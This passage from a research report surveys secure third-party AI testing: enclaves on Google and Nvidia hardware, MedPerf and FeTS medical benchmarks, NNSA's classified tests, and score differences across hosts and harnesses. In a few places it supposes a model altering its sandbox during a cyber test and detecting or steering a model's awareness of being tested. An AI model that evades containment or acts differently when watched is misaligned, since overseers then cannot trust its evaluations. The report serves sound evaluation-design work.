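Models that need many chips, such as Kimi K3, will be harder to test this way. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies an "implementation gap" between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

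### How much AVERI had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report on the same trial supports a weaker claim, because it admits three gaps:

- Google kept some proprietary code in the software that ran the model, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses a private signing key, so nobody else can rebuild the system and get the same hash.
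- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. In the design that Trask and colleagues recommend, each participant checks the chip maker's signature for itself.

In each case AVERI had to take Google's word for something that an enclave should let an outsider check.

The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud host and the chip maker not colluding against the customer. That is reasonable to assume when the host has no interest in the customer's data. But Google Cloud hosted this enclave and Google DeepMind owned the model, so the host belonged to the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Google would still have needed help from a chip maker or a way around the chips' defences to read the prompts by breaking the hardware's protection. However, it had physical control of the machine and supplied much of the evidence that the machine was secure.

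The trial therefore protected Google better than it protected AVERI. Google's weights stayed on Google's hardware, while AVERI's prompts went to Google's computers, as they would in an API test. The enclave still protected the prompts better than an API would have, because someone at Google would have had to tamper with the system to read them, and there is no evidence that anyone did.

The two sides could restore the original assumption by using a different cloud company. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft Azure, and Nvidia and Microsoft checked the attestation. But Google might refuse to put real weights in a competitor's data centre. In that case, the institute could at least insist on doing its own check of the chip maker's signature.

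The institute also needs to know that the enclave contains the right model. An enclave can show which file was tested, but not whether the developer's customers get the same one, so McCann-Sayles and Verma go too far when they write that auditors using an enclave know they are testing the correct weights. Beers and Toner suggest that future systems could detect when a developer swaps the audited model for another. Until such systems exist, the institute should record the hash of the weights and ask the developer to confirm in writing that the released model has the same hash.

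### Security reviews and physical attacks

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is cautious about enclaves. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) accepts that they shield data from direct inspection by a server's administrator, but concludes that the technology can't secure an entire system on its own. ANSSI advises customers to use it only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and wants providers to let customers attest the whole software stack remotely.

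Many of the attacks that researchers have used to break enclaves work through software, for example by inferring what an enclave is computing from tiny differences in timing (a "side channel"). Chip makers have fixed many of these flaws. More recently, academic teams have published physical attacks that use cheap equipment placed between a processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered keys that chips use to sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. Chip makers generally say they don't guarantee protection against an attacker with this kind of physical access.

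These attacks matter especially in a joint test because the host may be one of the two sides. If the developer hosts the enclave, it could try to extract the questions, and if the institute hosts it, it could try to extract the weights. Neither would need the chip maker's help, and locks and guards wouldn't stop a host that controls the building. The two sides could rent a machine from a company with no stake in the test, or agree to have staff from both watch the machine during the run.

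For classified questions, the institute should host the enclave at its own secure site. The developer would take some risk, but much less than if it handed over weights that anyone at the institute could read.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain a dangerous model during a cyber test. They suggest that if the model altered its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. This would probably take extra engineering, because an enclave measures its software as it loads, so a change to a running program might not affect the hash.

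### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chips, and didn't measure in the trial. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), which tested the generation that includes the H100, found a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for large models with long texts. McCann-Sayles and Verma give 5–7% for ordinary use.

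A GPU calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave. Most of the delay comes from its link to the main processor, which sends it instructions. The computer has to encrypt everything that crosses the link, copy it through a shared holding area and decrypt it on the other side. On a B300, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, Verma and Drean found that issuing one instruction took 26 microseconds in an enclave instead of 7.4. If a model needed 500 instructions to produce one token, the enclave would add 9.3 milliseconds per token. Software normally avoids most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command.

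Tools that read a model's activations can interfere with that shortcut. UK AISI's open-source library vllm-lens inserts code that copies the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips this code, so vllm-lens turns recording off, and the processor has to send every instruction separately.

For a technical brief, the campaign group Pour Demain measured how much the enclave increased running time. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips with vllm-lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report an increase of 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for another run, whose model is not named in their table.

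In that other run, the same job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens inside an enclave. The evaluator would wait about three and a half times as long as normal with vllm-lens alone, and almost five times as long with the enclave added. When the testers turned off recording without using vllm-lens, the enclave still added 33.1%, so the lack of recording explains nearly all of the extra delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep recordings for the layers that the evaluator isn't reading.

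Results on Blackwell chips vary more. Verma and Drean measured a delay of about 1% with software adapted to enclaves. With unadapted software, the delay was about 30% when the chips were busy and over 100% when they handled few requests at once. *The Serialized Bridge*, research from the enclave company Phala, reports that software changes cut a 13–27% slowdown to single digits. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also found a slowdown in the low single digits on correctly configured B200 chips. Tinfoil and Phala would benefit from showing that enclaves are fast, so their higher figures are more believable.

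| Task | Chips | Effect of the enclave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's general figure | H100 | Under 5% | Nvidia, cited by Trask and colleagues |
| GLM-5.1, ordinary answers | Eight H200s | 6.7% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| GLM-5.1, reading activations | Eight H200s | 33.4% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Ordinary answers, adapted software | B300s | As little as 1% more time per token | Verma and Drean |
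| Ordinary answers, unadapted software | B300s | About 30% to over 100% more time per token | Verma and Drean |
| Fine-tuning | H200s or B300s | 18–32% less work per hour | Verma and Drean |

The institute could afford even the larger delays in its biology test. At an illustrative price of $32 an hour for eight chips, a 38% slowdown would add $1,216 to the cost of a test that normally takes 100 hours. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

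### Reading internal signals without taking the weights

An enclave could also give evaluators some of the model's internal signals, such as activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" for this purpose. Software inside the enclave would carry out the evaluator's requests and return only permitted information, never the weights.

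Pour Demain's white paper describes a similar design. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it would allow four kinds of analysis:

- Activation capture records the model's activations.
- Representation steering changes an internal pattern while the model runs, such as one associated with suspicion of a test.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models made of many specialised parts, and shows which parts handle each token.
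- Input gradients show which parts of a question most affect the answer.

These signals can reveal the weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers, x, by a square table of weights, W, to produce y = Wx. An evaluator who had exact values of x and y for 4,096 independent examples could solve for all of W, which contains almost 17 million numbers. A text of about 3,000 words might supply enough examples.

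Both designs therefore restrict what leaves the enclave. The ICML paper calls this part a "governed egress pipeline". The institute could run its detector for test awareness inside the enclave and export only one score per answer. Its 300 questions would produce 300 numbers, far too few to reconstruct W. But this works only if the institute already knows what to look for. A researcher looking for unexpected patterns would want the raw activations, which the developer would have more reason to refuse.

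The ICML paper offers three ways to host the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but says developers still need to build and test the interface. Calling the technology ready seems fair on speed but optimistic on security, given ANSSI's caution and the gaps in Google's trial.

Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 shows that the approach is fast enough to use. It is weaker evidence of whether a developer would trust the approach with secret weights, because anyone can download GLM-5.1. The H200 chips also send data to one another without encryption, according to Verma and Drean, whereas Blackwell chips encrypt those links. A developer with a large closed model should probably insist on the newer chips. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak details of a model, which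 encrypting the links may not prevent.

### Cryptographic alternatives

Some cryptographic methods could protect a test without relying on a chip maker's secret keys. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process an encrypted question and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read. Secure multi-party computation divides the secrets among several computers so that none can read them alone.

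| Method | Hides the questions from the developer? | Hides the weights from the evaluator? | Shows which model ran? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Yes, on the same condition | It can, by recording a hash of the weights | From about 1% to over 100% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Not by itself | Yes | Yes | Usually far slower |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Usually far slower |
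| Multi-party computation | Yes, unless the computers' owners collude | Yes, on the same condition | Only with extra checks | Can be prohibitive |

*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford University's Hazy Research group, compares an enclave with other ways of keeping conversations with a cloud model private. It reports that existing techniques either reduce the quality of the answers or run "several orders of magnitude slower". With a large model and long inputs, its enclave added less than 1% to the running time. The comparison is only a rough guide, because it is more than a year old and doesn't give a separate figure for each method. Multi-party computation is also hard to use, because someone has to specify every computation formally, according to the online essay *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*.

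Suppose the model normally takes ten seconds to answer each of the institute's 300 questions. In an enclave with a 7% slowdown, the whole test would take about 54 minutes. With a method that was 1,000 times slower than normal, each answer would take almost three hours and the whole test would take 35 days. Such a method would be far too slow for an agent that produces millions of tokens in a single run.

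The institute could still use a slow method for a small part of the work, such as asking the developer for zero-knowledge proofs of three answers. The proofs would take a little over eight hours at that speed and would help to show that the developer's public service runs the same weights as the enclave. The developer would see those three questions, so the institute should choose ones it no longer needs to keep secret.

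## Taking the model to data that cannot be released

An enclave works only if both sides can send their secrets to it, but some test data can't leave its holder. A hospital may have no right to send out its patients' scans, and a government can't upload nuclear secrets to a developer's server. A competition organiser could lawfully release its hidden test set, but developers could then train on it. In all these cases the developer has to send the model to the data and trust someone else's computer.

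Models that read medical scans are small enough to travel easily, so much of the published experience comes from medicine.

### How MedPerf tests a model inside a hospital

MedPerf uses federated evaluation, in which each data holder runs the same model on its own data and returns only the scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe the process:

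1. A committee, which might include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, chooses a task, such as outlining brain tumours on scans. It decides which patients to include, how to label their scans and how to score the models.
2. The committee supplies software that prepares the data, an example model and software that calculates the scores. Each comes in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run on different computers.
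3. The developer packages its model in a container too and checks that it works with the benchmark. The committee then decides whether to admit it.
4. Each hospital labels its scans, runs the preparation software and registers a description of the dataset with MedPerf's central server.
5. The hospital downloads the model, verifies the file and runs it on the scans.
6. The scoring software compares the model's answers with the hospital's labels. Someone at the hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.
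7. The server combines the scores and shares them with whoever the committee's rules allow.

The server stores only the scores that hospitals have approved and the information needed to coordinate the test, such as where to download each container. It never holds the scans or the models.

A downloaded model is still outside code running on a computer that holds patient records. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), in *MedPerf*, an earlier account of the design, therefore gave new code no network access and only restricted access to local files. A hospital can disconnect the computer from the network during the test, which makes it easier to confirm that only the scores leave.

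MedPerf could also test a model available only through an API, such as GPT-4. The container would then hold software that sends each case to the developer's service, so patient data would leave the hospital. Karargyris and colleagues suggest using services that guarantee compliance with privacy law, but the hospital would have to trust that guarantee.

### The pilots and the brain tumour competition

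MedPerf's team ran four pilots. Two used public scans to test models that outline brain tumours and the pancreas, with each public dataset standing in for a hospital. Another used private videos of operations to test a model that recognises the stage of the surgery. The last ran in the cloud on public chest X-rays. The three pilots on public data showed that the software worked, but they had no private data to protect.

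The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge was a much larger trial, which in 2022 tested 41 models on brain scans from 32 institutions across six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 of the institutions were new and the other eight came from the test set of an earlier competition. Only five of the models were new entries. The organisers took the other 36 from the earlier competition, and six of those took the top six places.

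The challenge scored each model with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If a model marks 100 points as tumour, a specialist marks 120 and they share 90, the score is 180/220, or 0.82. Specialists score about the same when compared with one another on these scans.

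The winning model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it scored noticeably lower at several and failed badly on some patients. The best models scored about the same at any given institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing between the top few models would probably learn more by testing one on its own scans than by studying the ranking.

The organisers needed to see the scans to find out why models failed. They could do this with the scans they already held from the earlier competition. In one, the winning model had labelled signs of a different disease as swelling around the tumour. The organisers often had little more than a score when privacy rules kept the scans at the hospital.

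The hospital's labels can also be wrong. After the competition, the organisers inspected the labels of 1,201 patients from 16 institutions that could share them, and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, and others marked blood as tumour. Removing these cases barely changed the results, perhaps because the training data contained some of the same mistakes.

A hospital that can't share its scans could look for such errors itself by comparing its labels with a good model's outlines. When Zenk and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the two agreed, the fifth with the least agreement contained 54.4% of the cases with major errors. A doctor who rechecked only that fifth would tend to miss mistakes that the model had also made.

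The organisers spent several weeks setting up the software at all the sites, mostly fixing faults by email and video call. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took only 86 hours on one graphics chip, or a little over a minute per patient for each model. Five institutions still couldn't run all the models, largely because some older entries didn't work with their chips.

MedPerf's early users also complained of thin documentation and error messages. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents another platform for medical data, credits MedPerf with good control over what leaves each site, but says its longer-term weakness is that every benchmark needs its own software to convert hospitals' data into a common format. Even so, 51 institutions had registered data for a second FeTS study by August 2024, according to MLCommons.

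### Hiding the model from the hospital

In the original design, each hospital received a working copy of the model. Karargyris and colleagues left the model's owner to protect that copy. They acknowledged that a thief might use a model to reconstruct some of its training data, so a stolen medical model could expose patients at another hospital.

In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in Confidential Space, Google's enclave service. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, neither the hospitals nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test. FeTS researchers have used the system on private brain scans. One model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

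The 32-point gap is hard to interpret because Mitchell relays the companies' own account and doesn't say how they measured accuracy or how many patients each site had. Still, it fits the earlier finding that performance depends heavily on the site.

The new version protects the developer better, but the hospital has to send its scans out of the building in encrypted form, because the test runs on Google's machines. The hospital may need a legal basis for sending them. Google is at least a more neutral host here than it was in the Gemini trial, where it also owned the model.

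### Combining the hospitals' scores

Suppose three hospitals test the same diagnostic model and get these results. The last column shows roughly how far chance alone could move each score, using a 95% interval.

| Hospital | Cases | Correct answers | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88–92% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74–86% |
| C | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–74% |

The pooled score counts every case equally, and the model got 1,090 of 1,250 cases right, or 87.2%. The plain average counts every hospital equally and is (90% + 80% + 60%)/3, or 76.7%.

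The pooled score is the better guide to how many patients would get a wrong answer, provided each hospital's share of the test cases matches its share of real patients. These shares often won't match, because a hospital with more staff to label cases may contribute more of them. The plain average is the better guide to how the model would do at a typical hospital, if these three are typical.

Hospital A supplied 80% of the cases, so a serious failure at another hospital may barely change the pooled score. If C's score fell from 60% to 40%, the pooled score would drop by only 0.8 points, to 86.4%, while the plain average would drop to 70%. But the plain average gives C's 50 cases as much influence as A's 1,000, so a few unusual patients at C could change that average a lot.

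A fourth hospital can't decide whether to buy the model from either number. It should look at the separate scores and find which of the three hospitals has patients and scanners most like its own. If that is hospital C, the model is probably unsuitable, since the top of C's range is only 74%.

### What a small hospital's score can reveal

A score contains far less information than a scan, but it can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose a dishonest developer has a copy of one person's scan, knows that hospital C has included it in the test, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The developer submits a model that answers "no cancer" for every scan, then a second that answers "cancer" only for that scan. If the second model scores higher, the patient has cancer.

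One patient changes the score by 2 percentage points at hospital C but by only 0.1 points at hospital A, where rounding to the nearest whole number would usually hide the change. Breaking results down by age or sex makes the problem worse, because even a large hospital may have only a few patients in some groups.

A committee would probably reject a model that gave everyone the same answer, but a developer could hide the trick inside a model that otherwise worked well. Hospitals can protect patients by withholding scores for very small groups, limiting how often each developer can submit a model, or adding a little random noise to the results. They could also publish only the pooled score, but that would hide the differences between sites that made the FeTS results useful.

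### Secure environments under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will give evaluators another way to use records from many hospitals, without organising a network like MedPerf. Each member state must set up a health data access body, which can grant permits to use health records for purposes beyond a patient's own care. Those purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems and software in medical devices.

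The permit holder works in a secure processing environment, a computer system that keeps the records inside. Only people named in the permit can use it, the system logs what they do, and they can export only non-personal results, such as total scores. If a language model summarised 500 patients' records there, the evaluator could export its error rate but not a summary that identified someone. The evaluator also has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing, so a developer couldn't keep a bad score secret.

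Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genomic data, from March 2031. Until then, access depends on national law. Finland already has a similar system, in which an authority called Findata issues permits. A hospital that tests a model on its own records, as in MedPerf, would probably not need one of the new permits, because it isn't asking for anyone else's data, but it would still have to comply with privacy law.

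The new system may be too slow for the newest models. An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend that by another three. Collecting the data adds further delay. An evaluator should therefore apply before it knows exactly which models it will test, and ask for a permit that covers several.

The developer would also have to put its model inside the environment, which is easy for a small imaging model but not for a closed frontier model.

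### Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons

A weapons scientist can't question a model through an ordinary API without typing secrets into it. A correct answer could also be secret, even if the model worked it out from public sources, because US law automatically classifies most information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. The computer that receives the answer therefore has to be secure too.

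The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get the model to help with dangerous nuclear work. Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

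The experts then had to tell Anthropic what to fix without revealing secrets to its engineers. After a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level the company's staff were allowed to receive. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that looks for the worrying conversations as they happen.

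Anthropic tested the filter on more than 300 invented prompts to avoid using customers' conversations, and NNSA checked the filter's judgments. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the filter can flag harmless conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) puts its accuracy in testing at 96%. If that figure comes from the invented prompts, the filter made only about a dozen mistakes. Real users may phrase their questions in ways the invented prompts don't cover, although Anthropic says early results on real conversations are good.

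These figures describe the filter, not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons, which the secret tests examined. NNSA has good reason not to publish those tests' results, because a hostile government would learn from detailed scores which model to ask and which of its answers to believe. The public therefore has to take NNSA's and Anthropic's word that the tests were thorough.

NNSA may find it easier to run large models in future. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret nuclear weapons data. It will first be used for projects in the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to use AI in science, so the announcement isn't evidence that NNSA will test commercial models there.

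If a security service classified some of the European institute's biology questions, the institute could likewise send the developer an unclassified list of warning signs, without the questions or answers.

### Sending software to a hidden test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has long persuaded companies to send it their software. It began testing commercial face-recognition programs in 2000 and has accepted submissions continuously since 2017. Developers send compiled software, which NIST can run but can't easily read. NIST tests it on its own computers with photographs that it couldn't lawfully hand out, from sources such as visa applications and police records. It then publishes the results under each developer's name.

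For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. No single developer could have compared all these algorithms, because it would have needed the photographs and its competitors' software.

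Taking part is voluntary, but a good result helps a company sell to governments and airports, so many developers submit their software. NIST limits how often each developer can submit. A developer that could submit a new version every day could keep the changes that raised its score and gradually fit its software to photographs the developer had never seen.

Research competitions use the same arrangement. In *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), 14 inventors trained 19 algorithms to outline abdominal organs on 5,195 scans from 76 hospitals. The organisers then ran the algorithms themselves on 5,903 scans from 11 other hospitals. The new hospitals made the test harder and more realistic, since a model may have learned the quirks of the scanners that produced its training data.

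A closed frontier model is much harder to hand over than a face-recognition program, which runs on an ordinary server. CAISI is looking for other ways to protect both sides. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March to study tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. One aim is to measure how AI affects productivity at work, which could involve employers' private records.

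OpenMined has tried a simple version of this with Dailymotion, a French video platform. According to Beers and Toner, in 2023 Dailymotion gave outside researchers invented data to develop their code on, reviewed the code, and let it run on the real records, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendation system did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused to run the code, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research they would rather decline.

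## Making results from different places comparable

Suppose the European institute tests an open model on its own computers with 200 biology questions, and the model gets 70% right. A partner institute abroad draws another 200 questions from the same large pool and sends them to a company that hosts the model, which now gets 64% right. The model may be set up differently at the two venues, the company may be serving a different model from the one it advertises, or the gap may be chance. The institutes have to rule out these explanations before they can treat the two scores as measurements of the same thing.

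### How the set-up changes a score

The two institutes may have tested different files. Hosting companies often reduce a model's precision, and volunteers publish their own reduced-precision copies, some of which don't work at all (*Broken on Arrival*, 2026). One venue may also have filters or standing instructions that the other lacks.

Even when two places use identical files, the wording of the prompts and the randomness of the answers can differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs used different prompts, and their default temperatures, which control randomness, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with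 so few questions. In a separate analysis, Epoch found no significant difference between its own GPQA scores for top models and the developers' published ones. Scores on simple multiple-choice tests therefore seem fairly comparable across venues.

Scores on agent tests are less stable, because they depend more on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real software bugs, Epoch found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The type of interface can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on a test of customer-service agents through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most hosts offer.

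### One open model at eleven hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores from the first run and from an update on 20 August.

| Host | First run | Update |
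|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

The competition has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so Parasail was only one question behind the leaders and Azure was four behind. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's old serving software had not applied the requested reasoning effort and had run everything at "medium". CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which is probably the reason for much of its low score.

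Epoch later found similar faults at other hosts. Some cut answers short or had lower token limits than they advertised, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. Hosts also served a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

Moonshot AI publishes tests that anyone can run on a company hosting its Kimi models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the strange scores users reported came from incorrect sampling settings. The tests therefore check first that the host enforces the right settings, then compare its benchmark scores with Moonshot's. They include the 2025 AIME because long answers can expose faults that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot's service scored 98.4% on that benchmark. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on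 two eight-chip servers. Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it gains if customers distrust other hosts. But most of the tests are open, so a host that disagrees with a result can repeat them.

The partner institute could do the same. It could run a few hundred public questions through both its chosen host and the developer's service, and send the private questions to the host only if the scores agreed.

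### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The largest recent example of a harness effect is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026, of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

ARC Prize, which created the test, gives every company's model the same minimal Standard harness. The model is given everything it needs to solve each game, but keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

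| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from runs at different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to 80 at "low". With the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with reasoning switched off may write more of its reasoning into the notes that the harness keeps.

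OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the cause in July, based on tests of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

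OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings in its commercial products, since customers use those. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores these settings produce, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what a model can do in practice. ARC Prize prefers its Standard harness for comparing companies, because a harness built by one developer could favour that developer's model, but it now publishes both scores. For a test of dangerous abilities, the institute should give more weight to the stronger harness, since a capable attacker would use it.

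Scores from different harnesses shouldn't appear side by side without a warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### What national institutes learned by testing together

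In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B to find out how their methods differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise. The institutes chose GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes up answers. They knew these benchmarks were probably too easy, but they were studying the procedure more than the model. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices.

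| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Method for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They exchanged code and logs and found two causes. The teams had allowed different lengths of reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. For example, a program checking for "42" might mark "42 apples" as wrong. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore and the United States, which had used the same worked examples, were only 0.2 points apart. Britain was still 1.6 points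 below the United States, about two standard errors, perhaps because its examples were different.

The teams deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0. They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives). The American team spent more time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. Neither score is the model's "true" ability, so the institutes discussed reporting the range of scores across different prompts. They also suggested registering the method before a test so that a team couldn't choose its prompt after seeing the results.

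The American team also ran MMMLU, a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise that looked more closely at languages. Institutes from eight countries and the EU translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the scores also depended on the grader. A third model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades. The reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most often because the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grading model had accepted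 the warning.

The grading location also mattered. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers, including some to prompts about breaking copyright. One of these prompts involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so helping the user was no longer wrong.

The same report shows why evaluators need to give a model's exact name. It identifies one model as Mistral Large and lists both models as having 20–30 billion parameters. But the open-weight Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so a reader who wants to repeat the test can't be sure which model to download.

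The third exercise, on agents, was the network's largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and a separate set of cyber tests. Automated graders did worse in this exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one of the two graders disagreed with people on about 23% of the agents' runs and the other on about 28%. Both were more lenient than people in most languages.

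For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other barely changed. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but that may not hold for newer models, which can make better use of a long run. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated what they could do.

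These exercises mostly tried to make the venues alike, but Singapore and South Korea let them differ in a later test of whether agents leak data during routine office work. The two countries' institutes agreed on 12 tasks, then each built its own test environment (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). For example, Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between agent and user. None of the three agents tested completed every task correctly and safely.

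Running identical software at every site makes small differences between models easier to measure, but a bug in it will affect every site in the same way. If two independently built tests find the same weakness, it is less likely to be an artifact of one harness. The European institute could share its harness with its partner for the main test and ask the partner to write its own version of a few tasks.

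Institutes could also agree on common rules. Britain's Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the UK planned to use a July meeting of the institutes to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### Checking which model answered

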